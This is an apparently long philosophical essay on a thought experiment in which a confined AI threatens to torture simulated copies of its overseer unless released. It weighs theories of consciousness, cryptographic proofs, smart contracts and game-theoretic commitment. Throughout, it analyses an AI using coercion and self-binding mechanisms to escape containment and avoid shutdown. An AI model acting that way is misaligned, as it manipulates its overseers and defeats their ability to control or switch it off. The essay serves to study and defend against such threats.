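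The threatener would still have to show that the model is faithful at the right level of detail. Kanai and Ma also require that the machine's physical states carry the organization, which a proof about a program doesn't establish. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a less demanding functionalist view, in which the software matters even if it runs on a virtual machine, as a program in a zkVM does.

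### If the physical machine decides

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a physical system's power to constrain its own past and future states, to the extent that this power can't be divided among its parts. The theory measures it with a quantity called Φ (phi). *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) cites an example of three systems that implement the same function and behave identically as wholes, but differ in causal structure and Φ. In IIT, even inactive elements, such as a neuron that stays silent throughout, contribute to the causal structure.

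*Consciousness* (2014), by Tononi and Christof Koch, argues against digital minds on the grounds that consciousness requires real causal power. Mass bends space-time, but a computer simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. In the same way, they argue, a simulated brain has only simulated causal power. The computer has real causal power of its own, but *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that the computer would probably divide into many small parts with no meaningful structure, whatever software it ran. On this view, a silicon brain whose physical connections resembled those of a natural brain would be conscious.

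Kanai and Ma reply that this verdict depends on treating the hardware elements as the units of analysis, which is itself a choice made by an outside observer. It also depends on IIT's exclusion postulate, which allows a system to be conscious at only one level of detail. Without that postulate, a simulation might be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever happens at the level of its transistors. This reply doesn't show that IIT is wrong, and Kanai and Ma don't claim that it does.

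If IIT is right, a proof about the program is worthless as evidence of consciousness, because the same program could run on hardware with high or low Φ. Attestation would matter more, since a chip's signature identifies the hardware, but it would work against the threatener. A valid report from an ordinary Intel or AMD processor would be evidence that the copy runs on the kind of machine that IIT rules out as conscious. To frighten a believer in IIT, the threatener would need a machine wired like a brain, and engineers would have to inspect it, because a signature from a standard chip can't verify such wiring.

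### If only living things are conscious

John Searle's Chinese Room is the classic argument against minds made of software. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. The answers may be perfect, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concludes that following formal rules isn't enough for understanding. He attributes the mind to the causal powers of the brain's biology. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson makes the obvious reply, with some sarcasm, that Searle doesn't explain what these powers consist of.

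In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth (2025) defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Engineers deliberately separate a computer's software from its hardware, but Seth argues that nobody can draw such a line in a brain. Some neurons, for instance, fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signals also help keep them alive. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves, and Seth connects emotion and the feeling of being a self to the brain's regulation of the body. On his view, simulating all this would not produce consciousness, just as simulating rain does not make a computer wet.

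A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that the weather comparison doesn't hold for everything, since a simulated calculator really adds numbers. The comparison therefore can't settle whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition. Seth accepts that simulating something is enough to produce it if it is a computation. His case rests on biology, but Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth cites might not be unique to living things.

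Seth says his arguments don't disprove computational functionalism. But if he is right that computation isn't enough for consciousness, no proof of a digital run would help the threatener. It could try growing a copy of Dave's brain from living cells, but then it would have no execution trace to prove anything about.

Aaronson suggests, without committing himself to it, that a conscious system may also have to keep turning microscopic fluctuations into permanent large-scale records, in a way that nobody can undo or copy exactly. A digital program fails this condition if outsiders can copy its state exactly and rerun it. Proof systems need an exact digital description of the computation, so on this view, having the description needed for a proof is a reason to doubt that the simulation is conscious.

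### A simulation run entirely on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, a threatener could run the whole simulation on data that stays encrypted. You could decrypt the result with the key and find that the machine had been simulating a brain, but without the key each state of the machine looks like a random string. Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with asking what happens if someone simulates your brain this way and hides the only key in another galaxy.

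In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), the blogger jessicata argues that an encrypted simulation is probably conscious if an ordinary digital one would be. When the decryption key is beside the computer, the encryption is just another software layer. Moving the key a centimetre away shouldn't remove the consciousness, and neither should moving it another centimetre, so the key can be a light-year away. Destroying it there shouldn't matter either, because nothing that happens a light-year away can immediately affect experience here. The encrypted mind would therefore be conscious even if no key existed.

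One objection is that if the simulation is encrypted, nobody without the key could work out the mind's contents from the machine's physical state in any reasonable time. Jason Resch describes the resulting dilemma in a mailing-list post, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. Either the encrypted mind is conscious and somehow has access to its own states without the key, or it is a philosophical zombie, behaving like a person without any experience, at least until someone decrypts it.

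Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes Daniel Gottesman's more vivid version of the first half. Alice has some encrypted emails but no key. She uploads her brain, encrypts it in the same way, and has the computer simulate her reading the emails. Inside the encryption, she would seem to read them in plain text, but she couldn't bring the contents out without a computation as hard as breaking the code.

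Replying to that post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that Alice would experience nothing inside the encrypted simulation unless she knew the key or could break the encryption. Her argument uses a theory on which a program is running only if the physical world would have been different had the program given different outputs. What would have been different depends on what Alice knows. Without the key, she can't predict how her choices would change the machine's states, so from her perspective the program isn't running. It seems strange that whether someone has experiences could depend on what they know about cryptography. But jessicata's conclusion, that a mind may know things which can't be worked out efficiently even from a complete knowledge of physics, is also hard to accept.

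Encryption is less of an obstacle to the proof itself. The threatener could prove that it encrypted the committed starting state and then performed every encrypted step correctly. If the encryption settings are properly chosen, the final data then encrypts the right final state, even if the threatener has since destroyed the key. Dave could have excellent evidence that the program ran even though nobody, including the threatener, could ever decrypt the data. A functionalist who accepts jessicata's argument should take that proof as seriously as a proof about an unencrypted run.

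### A stored trace that nobody runs again

After the run ends, the trace of the simulated Dave's five minutes may stay on a disk for years, and a prover may check it. Does storing or checking the trace cause anyone to live through those minutes again?

*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) covers the classic discussion by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. He starts with a machine called Klara that performs a supposedly conscious computation, and turns it into another, Olympia, that merely replays a recording of Klara's states. Olympia seems too simple to be conscious. One could say this is because Olympia, unlike Klara, couldn't have responded to a different input, so Maudlin attaches a spare Klara to every step, ready to take over if anything deviates. Nothing does, so the spares never move, and it would be odd if connecting idle machinery could make Olympia conscious.

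Kanai and Ma answer that the ability to respond differently must belong to parts already helping to produce the present state. The registers in their toy machine meet this condition, but Maudlin's spare parts don't. A file on a disk also fails, because the states it stores don't cause one another.

The case is harder when the file is checked. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) denies consciousness to a system that replays the right activity without checking at every step that it is still on course. A prover does perform a kind of check, since it verifies that each state follows from the one before. But suppose someone changes y from 1 to 0 in the second state of the toy trace. In the running machine, both later states would change, but in the stored trace they stay as they were, and the check fails at the next step because the new x no longer equals the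 old y. The check detects the change but doesn't recompute the later states, so by Kanai and Ma's standard the checked trace is still only a recording.

A prover that recomputes the states, as Solberg's does, might create another victim. Dave needn't worry about doing so by checking the proof, because his own computer never recomputes the states.

Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, argues step by step that if a brain obeying classical physics produces experience, then writing out a certain long sequence of digits must produce the same kind of experience. Salom takes this as a reason to doubt that classical physics can explain consciousness. A functionalist can instead reject one of the steps, and a good way to do so is to argue that experience depends on states causing one another, which states that someone merely writes down don't do.

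### Lists of indicators

Philosophers don't agree about consciousness, so in 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors proposed a method for assessing actual AI systems that uses several theories. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) explains that researchers using the method take indicators of consciousness from the leading scientific theories and check whether an AI system has them. The 2025 version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, treats the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower one's confidence that a particular system is conscious, not as a pass-or-fail test.

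The method takes computational functionalism as a working assumption, as Seth notes of the 2023 report. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* questions both that assumption and whether anyone can yet judge that a specific AI is conscious. Butlin, Bayne and colleagues (2026) discuss another concern, mimicry, in *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants*. A threatener has a motive to build a program that merely mimics a conscious one.

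Kanai and Ma mention several features that different theories consider important. A threatener could turn some of them into statements about its program:

| Feature | A statement that the threatener could prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | The output of a component later becomes part of its own input | Whether the loop has to exist in the hardware too |
| Global availability | Whatever enters a small central store reaches every component on a list | Which components count, and how small the store must be |
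| Higher-order monitoring | On a set of test inputs, one variable predicts whether the program has perceived something correctly | Whether the variable represents the program's own state or just correlates with it |
| Regulation of emotion | A variable rises when the simulated body is injured and makes the program avoid the cause | Whether this feels bad |
| Integrated causal power, as in IIT | None, since it belongs to the physical machine | How to measure it in a real computer |

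The fourth row matters most to the threat, because a conscious program that never feels bad can't suffer. A few lines of code can satisfy it, and the two-bit toy system already has recurrence. Bostrom and Shulman observe that many theories, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems are conscious to some degree. They suspect that either the theories or these readings of them are wrong. So proof that a program he can't see meets a whole list of indicators would reassure Dave very little.

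If the threatener proved that it was running a faithful emulation of Dave, checking for indicators of consciousness would add almost nothing, because the emulation would have whatever functional features Dave has. Indicators would be more useful for a program that predicts Dave well by other means, since it is unclear whether such a program has a mind at all.

### What an undecided skeptic should think

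Dave may well be unsure which theory is right. Suppose he gives functionalism a credence of 0.5, IIT 0.2 and biological naturalism 0.3. Suppose the threatener has proved that it ran a program, and Dave thinks the probability that the program would be conscious is 0.9 if functionalism is true and 0 if either of the other theories is true. His credence that the copy is conscious is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Better evidence that the model is faithful could raise it to 0.5, but no higher, because that evidence doesn't bear on which theory is true.

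The same limit applies to his fear of being a copy. If digital copies like these aren't conscious, he must be the original, since he is having experiences. Elga's principle therefore makes his credence that he is one of N copies c × N/(N + 1), where c is his credence that such copies are conscious. This assumes that the number of copies doesn't change his view of the theories. With three million copies and c = 0.45, the result is just under 45%.

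Someone who is certain that no digital run is conscious can therefore conclude that they aren't a digital copy. Aaronson reasons similarly about Boltzmann brains, hypothetical brains that form by chance in the far future of the universe, with false memories. If his condition for consciousness is correct, these brains aren't conscious, so we can't be them, however many there may be.

The argument is valid, but jessicata considers it presumptuous to rule out living in a computer simulation on the basis of a philosophy of mind. According to a comment on *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, a simulated brain would form the same beliefs about its experiences as the original, because introspection responds only to the causal structure they share. So every simulated Dave would also say that he was conscious and therefore couldn't be a simulation. If biological naturalism is true, the simulations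 aren't conscious and nobody is mistaken, but if it is false, three million people have reassured themselves with an unsound argument.

Dave can therefore be no more reassured than he is confident in the theory. If he is 95% sure that digital copies feel nothing, and there are three million of them, he must still accept a probability of nearly 5% that he is one of them, which is a lot when the penalty is a thousand years of torture.

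## Whether the threatened harm can be proved in advance

Suppose Dave accepts that the copies exist, model him and can feel pain. A proof of execution shows that a computation has already been done, but Dave is being threatened with what will happen to the copies if he refuses. How much the proof helps the threatener depends on when the harm takes place. The threatener may claim that it has already tortured copies that refused, that it is torturing copies now and will stop if Dave complies, or that it will start if he refuses.

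### Past, present and future harm

In all three versions, the threatener has to turn "suffering" into something that a proof system can check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes ZkAudit, a method for auditing AI models that has a suitable form. The owner commits to a model and its training data, an auditor names a function F, and the owner proves the value of F on the committed data. Dave could likewise name a function of the copy's trace, such as the number of simulated seconds in which certain pain-related neurons fire above a given rate. The proof might show that the answer is 290 out of 300. Whether anyone suffers during those seconds still depends on whether the program is faithful and conscious.

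Harm already done is the easiest to prove. The threatener would prove that a copy typed a refusal at a certain step and that F was high from then on. But the threatener chooses which runs to show, and it might also have tortured the copies that complied without disclosing it. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach et al., 2025) describes a similar problem, in which a company that hosts an AI agent discloses only some of its outputs, and calls it cherry-picking. To show that the harm depended on the answer, the threatener could restore a copy to the moment of its decision, overwrite the answer, and prove what happened in both runs.

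Even if the AI proves that it has tortured copies of Dave, he can do nothing for copies whose torture is over. A reader of Armstrong's story pointed out in 2010 that the AI could tell the original it had already tortured or spared his copies, based on its simulation of him, so switching it off wouldn't prevent anything. Someone who only wants to rescue the copies would then have a reason to switch it off anyway. Proof of past harm frightens Dave mainly because it suggests what the AI will do to other copies, and he may be one of them.

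If the harm is under way, there is somebody to rescue. With enough machines and a steady supply of random numbers from Dave, the threatener could prove that F was high until a few seconds ago. Dave would comply to make the harm stop, but a proof of execution can only show that a computation was done, not that it is no longer running anywhere. The threatener could prove that one copy has gone into an idle state, then load a saved state on another machine and continue there. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions that ransomware becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. A ransomware victim can see whether the files open again, but Dave can't check whether the harm has stopped.

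If the program's rule is simple enough, the threatener may be able to prove from its text that F will be high if anyone runs the program and Dave has refused. Proving that the harm will occur also requires showing that someone will run the program, which is a prediction about the world that no analysis of the text can establish.

Dave might ask for more detail about what the copy would go through. Nobody knows how to work out a simulated brain's later states without running the simulation, so the threatener would have to run it, and thereby inflict the threatened harm, before it could prove anything detailed about those states.

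### What a threatener gains by binding itself

The threatener therefore needs to give Dave a reason to expect that the program will run. A simple game shows why the threatener's word isn't enough. Suppose the threatener gains 10 and Dave loses 10 if Dave complies, torturing the copies uses computing resources worth 1 to the threatener, and Dave values preventing the torture at 100.

| Dave | Threatener | Threatener's payoff | Dave's payoff |
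|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Spares the copies | 10 | −10 |
| Complies | Harms the copies | 9 | −110 |
| Refuses | Spares the copies | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | Harms the copies | −1 | −100 |

Game theorists solve such a game by working backwards from the last move. Once Dave has refused, the threatener gets 0 by sparing the copies and −1 by harming them, so it spares them. Dave foresees this and refuses.

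*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) examines how such games change if a player can first deploy a program that acts on its behalf. In the model, this amounts to cutting branches off the tree of possible moves. Without such a program, the threat is empty, because carrying it out after Dave refuses would be irrational. The threatener can make it credible by cutting off the branch where Dave refuses and it spares the copies. Dave then has to choose between complying, which gives him −10, and refusing, which gives him −100. He complies, and the threatener gets its 10 without torturing anyone.

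Dave could do the same and deploy a program that removes his own ability to comply. But according to Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, a player who deploys first can make its program depend on the one the other player deploys later. A threatener that deployed first could therefore write its program to punish anyone who makes himself unable to comply.

All this assumes that nobody can restore a branch once a player has cut it off. A threatener that wants to bind itself has to find a machine that makes such cuts permanent.

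### A rule inside a protected machine

The threatener could write its rule as a program and load it into a TEE. The chip would then attest to code that Dave can read, such as "if the AI is still confined at noon, start harming the copies". If nobody has extracted the chip's key, Dave knows what the program does whenever it runs. Allen and colleagues call this property integrity. A threat of future harm also requires what they call availability, which means that the program is running when people need it.

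A trusted execution environment (TEE) can't guarantee that the program inside it will keep running. *Ekiden* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains that the host, the machine's operator, can terminate the program at any time, delay its messages and decide when it runs. The host can also delay clock readings, so the program can establish only that the current time is no earlier than the reading. If the threatener is the host and changes its mind, it can switch the machine off, so the rule doesn't bind it. Grigor and colleagues' system has the same limitation, since its guarantees apply only to outputs that the host eventually delivers.

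The rule also fails to protect the copies if Dave complies. If he releases the AI at 11:55, the host can withhold that news from the program, which will then follow its rule and start the torture. Cheng and colleagues also describe rewind attacks, in which the host restarts a program from an old saved state and the program cannot detect that the state is out of date. In any case, the threatener supplied the model of Dave, so it can keep and use a duplicate outside the TEE however it likes.

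If someone else runs the machine, that person has the power switch and, as with any rented server, may well use it.

### A contract that no single party can stop

Thousands of independent computers maintain a public blockchain, a shared record that changes only when they agree. A smart contract is a program stored in that record, and the whole network runs it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about AI agents that outlive their owners, notes that even a smart contract's author can't withdraw it. In 2016, halting one rogue contract, called The DAO, required a disputed split of the Ethereum network.

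In the same year, Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi analysed contracts that pay for crimes. Broadly, such a contract holds a reward and releases it automatically when someone supplies evidence of the crime, so the two sides don't have to trust each other. The scheme works only for crimes whose evidence a program can check, which rules out much harm in the physical world. But a threatener could at least give a contract proof that a given simulation ran and that F was high.

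The copies are far too big to run on the blockchain itself, which would be the simplest plan. According to Cheng and colleagues, a million additions on Ethereum cost $26.55 in August 2017, roughly 100 million times as much as in Amazon's cloud. A simulation that updates a trillion numbers a thousand times a second needs at least a quadrillion additions a second. At the 2017 price, one second of simulated Dave would cost about $27 billion, and five minutes about $8 trillion. If the price had since fallen a thousandfold, five minutes would still cost about $8 billion.

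The data in an ordinary smart contract is also public, so the threatener couldn't keep its model of Dave secret. Because every computer on the contract's network repeats the same work, a single simulation of Dave would run thousands of times. If Bostrom is right that identical brains have separate experiences, there would be thousands of victims.

A more practical plan is to keep only the rule and some money on the blockchain and do the computing elsewhere. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes networks that sell computing power to anyone, including a contract, and TEEs that can prove to a blockchain which code they ran. In Ekiden, a system by Cheng and colleagues, machines with TEEs do the computing and the blockchain stores the encrypted state. If one machine crashes, another can take over, so switching one off only causes a delay. This is a threatener's best way of binding itself,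 since no single party can shut the system down.

Carrying out the threat still depends on people who may not cooperate, because somebody has to pay for the machines. Hu and Fangting explain that an AI agent on a blockchain freezes when its wallet is empty. Torturing three million copies for a thousand years each, at real-time speed with one machine per copy, would take three billion machine-years. Even at an unrealistically low price of a dollar per machine-year, the threatener would have to deposit $3 billion in advance.

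The contract also needs an outside service, which blockchain developers call an oracle, to report whether Dave has complied. As Allen and colleagues point out, an oracle can guarantee only that information came from a particular source, not that it is true. A threatener that controls the source can collect what it demanded and then report that Dave refused. If Dave controls the source, he can report that he has complied and leave the door locked. A neutral source might refuse to take part, and Hu and Fangting expect people who can't stop a contract to isolate it by withholding information from it and freezing its funds.

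A more basic problem is that Armstrong's AI has only a text terminal. If it could deploy contracts and hire computers around the world, it would already have escaped in the sense that matters most to Dave.

### Programs that read each other

A player can also show its intentions by letting the other side read its program. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz imagines players who each submit a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the others before choosing a move. He applies this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both submit the program "if the other program is the same as this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". Both then cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would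 then defect.

Tennenholtz proves, much more generally, that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others were trying to hold its payoff down. In the game with Dave, the threatener can secure 0 and Dave only −100, since the threatener can harm the copies whatever Dave does. So one pair of programs sustains compliance, with payoffs of 10 for the threatener and −10 for Dave. In that pair, the threatener's program harms the copies unless Dave's program is the expected one, and Dave's program refuses unless the threatener's is the expected one. Another pair sustains refusal without harm, with payoffs of 0 for both. The theorem gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other, so being able to read the threatener's program doesn't by itself mean that Dave should give in.

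The theorem also assumes that the shared computer runs the programs the players submitted and that somebody carries out the moves those programs choose. Tennenholtz notes that the computer doesn't have to be the authority that carries them out. A threatener with its own hardware could show Dave a frightening program and run a different one. Dave isn't a program, so he can't submit himself to a shared computer.

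*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". They depend on comparing texts, so an extra space could count as a betrayal. In later versions, programs simulate one another or search for proofs about one another's behaviour. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof language Lean to check the theory of programs that search for proofs of limited length, and extends the theory to players who see each other only in part. A player who receives no information about the other's program is effectively back in the original game. In the paper's experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation.

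Dave's threatener may be able to simulate him, but he sees only what it shows him. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work showing that the ability to simulate others can help players cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

### Trusting the mechanism and trusting its context

A 2026 essay about deals between humans and AIs distinguishes trust in a verification mechanism from trust in the context that gives its result meaning. In its example, a child promises not to play a video game during exam week, and the parents lock the console in a safe with a timer. They can inspect the safe, which is the mechanism. But the child could still break the promise by playing at a friend's house, and the parents can't rule that out by inspecting the safe.

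In a simulation threat, the mechanism is the proof system, the chip or the blockchain contract. Dave can have experts examine all of these and may come to trust them highly. The context consists of the assumptions that connect the mechanism to the threat: that F measures suffering, that the program Dave has seen is the one that decides what happens to the copies, that news of his compliance will reach that program, and that no other copies exist. Better cryptography would strengthen the mechanism without making the context any more certain.

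The context matters most for the promise to spare the copies. Refusing has an expected payoff of −100a, where a is Dave's credence that the copies will suffer if he refuses. Complying has an expected payoff of −10 − 100b, where b is his credence that they will suffer if he complies. Complying is therefore better only if a − b is greater than 0.1. A contract that made torture certain if Dave refused would raise a to 1, but he should still refuse if he thought the threatener was 95% likely to torture the copies even after he complied.

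The essay also distinguishes checks made before a promise can be broken from checks made afterwards. The safe prevents the child from breaking the promise, whereas an alert on the parents' phone only tells them that the child has broken it. An alert is useful if they can still do something about it. Once Dave has released a superhuman AI, he probably can't contain it again, so learning that it has gone on torturing his copies would come too late to help him. Proof that the threatener had punished a refusal would also come too late for the person who refused, though it might influence the next person the threatener approached.

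### The threatener's choice after a refusal

Without a binding contract, the threatener faces the choice between 0 and −1 again once Dave refuses. Torturing the copies would use computing power that could go to its other aims, and it couldn't change the answer Dave has already given. Unless the threatener enjoys cruelty, it has no reason within that encounter to carry out the threat. Dave therefore has good reason to doubt the last of the five claims even if he accepts the other four.

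The usual reply is that the threatener may expect to make more threats. With the payoffs above, torturing the copies lowers its payoff by 1, and each later act of compliance raises it by 10. Following through is worthwhile if it increases the expected number of people who comply later by more than 0.1. A proof of past harm is then useful, because the threatener can send it to everyone it approaches next. But those people can't see the program, so a threatener that could pass off a few lines of code as a suffering person would get the same reputation at a much smaller loss, without torturing anyone.

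Reputation is also a weak motive for Armstrong's AI. If Dave shuts the AI down for good in response to the threat, it will have no later victims and no computer on which to torture anyone. One reader suggested in 2010 that other AIs with the same goals might carry out the punishment for it, but Dave has even less evidence for that than for the copies.

A threatener might instead follow a fixed policy of carrying out every threat, without weighing the costs again after each refusal. It could have chosen the policy itself, or its makers could have built or trained it that way. Dave can't dismiss such a threatener on the grounds that the torture would gain it nothing, because it doesn't take that into account. The policy can also be sensible. If a share s of the people it threatens give in, the threatener gets 10s − (1 − s) per threat on average, which is positive if more than one in eleven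 give in.

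## Whether the skeptic should examine the proof at all

So far Dave has examined whatever the threatener sent him, but he could also leave the file unopened. A threatener makes a proof because it expects the proof to change his answer. If it knew that he would never look, it would have no reason to make the proof or the copies.

### The exchange of 2010

The reader of Armstrong's story who doubted that most people could follow a proof of the AI's commitment to its threat also thought of a simpler defence: refusing to look at the proof. The reader soon realised that an AI could refuse too, so the defence didn't depend on human limitations. The reader then asked more generally why anyone would bother to check an opponent's commitment if they would be better off had the opponent been unable to make it.

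Another reader answered that the AI has already committed to carrying out the threat against anyone who refuses to inspect its code. The first reader agreed that anyone who believed this would inspect the code, but asked what causal mechanism or chain of reasoning would lead them to believe it rather than believe that the AI had made no such commitment.

It is hard for the AI to give Dave a good reason to open the file. It can add to its message that it will also torture the copies of people who don't open it, but a bluffer can add the same sentence just as easily, so reading it shouldn't change Dave's credence. The AI benefits from a commitment to do this only if Dave believes in it, and it benefits just as much if he believes in one it never made, so he can't infer that a clever AI would really make the commitment. A proof of the commitment wouldn't help either, because Dave would have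 to look at that too. The AI would need evidence that reaches him without his cooperation, such as a record of what it did to other people who refused to look.

### Being out of reach

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed the general problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book about bargaining and nuclear deterrence. A threat works only if it reaches its target, so a person can escape it by being unable to receive the message, provided the threatener knows this.

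*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a 2009 forum post by cousin_it, retells Schelling's example of two people who parachute into unknown mountains and have to meet. They have maps and radios, but neither knows where the other has landed. If one radio can send but not receive, its owner can announce a position and stay there, and the other person has to do all the climbing. It may therefore be worth breaking the radio's receiver on purpose.

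The post also describes using the idea against someone who kept sending threats. Ignoring the threats only led to worse ones. What worked was blocking the sender's phone number and e-mail address, spending a lot of time away from home, and pretending not to have received anything that still got through.

A reader of that post objected that the other parachutist can't tell whether the radio is broken, and so should distrust the claim. Dave has the same problem, since anyone can say they haven't opened a file. Another comment suggests that the method of proof matters. Suppose an AI can prove to another AI what its program is, and the recipient can't credibly deny having received the proof. Then the first AI to adopt a program that insists on an unfair deal, and prove that it has, gets its way. If the proof works only when both sides take part, the recipient can prevent this by refusing.

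Dave can avoid an interactive proof by not sending the random challenges it needs. The threatener has then proved nothing to him and knows it. A proof in a single file is harder to avoid, because his colleagues can check it and tell him the result unless he asks them beforehand not to. If the result is on the front page of a newspaper, he can't avoid it, and he needs a policy of refusing even when he knows the proof is good.

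### The reset policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had such a policy. He commented on Armstrong's story that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, and so would never find himself in one. Wei Dai, another reader, had pointed out that the AI might already have tortured the copies before anyone pressed the button. Yudkowsky explained that his policy doesn't depend on acting before the torture starts. Any AI that knows him well enough to simulate him also knows that he would switch it off, which is bad for the AI, so it has nothing to gain by making the threat or carrying it out.

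This argument is clever because it turns the threatener's main asset, its model of Yudkowsky, against it. A faithful model would predict the reset, and a model too poor to predict it is probably also too poor for Elga's principle to cover the copies. Another reader wrote that an AI that threatens such a person either is suicidal or can't really simulate them.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed ignoring threats in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Where people can see one another's dispositions, he favoured being someone who ignores threats and keeps promises.

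Yudkowsky's policy allows him to look at the proof. A later commenter preferred not to look, because they thought good evidence that somebody could simulate them perfectly would put them in trouble. They concluded that they should commit in advance to running away from anyone who tried to provide it.

Running away has one advantage over looking and refusing, which is that the less Dave reads, the less the AI can experiment with. An AI with millions of copies of Dave can try a different message on each until it finds one that works, and some people's resolve might fail against the right argument. Suppose Dave would hold out against all but one in 100,000 of the messages the AI could write. If the AI tries a million of them, it should find about ten that persuade him.

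### What the policy does to the threatener's profit

Suppose a threatener spends 10 to run the copies and prove that it is running them, and gains 100 if Dave yields. If he yields with probability q, its expected profit is 100q − 10, so it expects to profit only if q is above 0.1.

The table assumes that Dave never yields without having looked, and that he sometimes fails to keep to his policy.

| Dave's policy | Chance that he looks | Chance that he yields if he looks | Overall chance that he yields | Threatener's expected profit |
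|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 40% | 30 |
| Not looking | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | −7.5 |
| Looking and refusing | 100% | 4% | 4% | −6 |

Either policy makes the threat unprofitable, though neither is perfect. Both are less secure if the prize is much larger relative to the resources the threat requires. A confined AI might value its freedom at a million, and then a one in 100,000 chance of getting it would be enough to make the threat worthwhile.

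A reset is a better deterrent than a plain refusal because the AI loses more if it fails. If the AI loses another 200 by being switched off, its expected gain is 100q − 10 − 200(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 70%. To deter an AI that values its freedom at a million, the loss from a reset has to be comparable. An AI that expects its keepers to shut it down soon anyway would lose little from a reset.

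The example also counts against demanding a proof and yielding if it is good, though this may look like the most careful policy. Bluffing takes little effort, so a person who yields without proof will attract bluffers, but bluffers don't simulate anyone. If Dave insists on proof, a bluffer gets nothing from him, while a threatener that makes the copies earns 90. His policy gives the threatener a reason to create the victims he was worried about. If he refuses to look, he will still receive bluffs, but a bluff that he refuses harms nobody.

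### If the threatener doesn't know the policy

A policy deters only a threatener that knows or predicts it. Suppose the threatener can't tell who has the policy, and half of those without it would yield. If a share h of the population has the policy, the average chance of yielding is 0.5 × (1 − h), which stays above one in ten until h reaches 80%. While h is below 80%, people with the policy receive threats like everyone else, and their only benefit from it is that they don't give in.

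Dave's laboratory could publish a rule that any threat leads to a shutdown, screen what the AI writes, and require several people to agree before anyone releases the AI. An AI can believe such a rule more easily than one person's claim to be stubborn. If the AI can't predict Dave at all, it has no faithful copies of him to threaten.

The threatener might have unfaithful simulations, though. A reader replied to Yudkowsky that the AI could simulate many people who were very like him but wouldn't press the button. The reader didn't think this gave Yudkowsky much reason to fear being one of them, but said it "could still get ugly". The policy protects Dave from a threatener that wants something from him in particular, but it does less for people who resemble him and lack his resolve.

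### Threateners that commit first

A threatener could also commit to threatening everybody, whatever their policies. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that if both sides then keep their commitments, the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and both lose. Whoever makes their commitment known first seems to have the advantage, and the reader concluded that anyone who might ever want to blackmail somebody should publicly commit to it at once.

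*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents can end up racing to make commitments. It concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences, and so don't care whether someone's past malice produced their options. If Dave is like this and the threatener has already bound itself, he will give in if he expects refusing to be worse. This makes it worthwhile to bind oneself early.

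Committing to refuse blackmail makes more sense than committing to threaten people even if they won't yield, as a reply to the 2010 comment pointed out. A person who commits to refusing wants fewer threats, and gets fewer if others know about the commitment. With the payoffs above, a threatener loses 10 on each threat that fails. Threatening everyone earns an average of 100s − 10 per person, where s is the share who yield. That is a loss if fewer than one in ten yield, so the more people refuse, the less reason a threatener has to commit to threatening everyone.

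*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), accepts that if both sides bind themselves before looking, both may have to carry out disastrous threats. But it argues that nobody needs to hurry. One of the deadlines it gives for making a commitment is the moment you read and verify the other side's. If that is right, Dave can keep thinking about his policy until he opens the file. A threatener that punishes people for making themselves unable to comply also has to tell them about the punishment, so it again faces the problem of convincing somebody who isn't looking.

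Dave's policy doesn't help against a threatener that has already committed to carrying out its threat, or that someone built to carry out threats whatever the consequences. Such a threatener will torture the copies anyway. The case for the policy assumes that these threateners are much rarer than those that want to make a profit.

### The risk to a skeptic who may be a copy

How rare these threateners have to be depends on what Dave stands to lose. Suppose he loses 100 by yielding and counts the torture as a loss of 10,000. If he is known to yield, he will certainly be threatened and lose 100. If he is known to refuse, he still meets a threatener that doesn't care with probability e, so his expected loss is 10,000e. Refusing is better if e is below 1%. But the threatener chooses the stakes. If the torture counts as a loss of ten billion, e has to be below one in 100 million, and it is hard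 to be that sure about anything.

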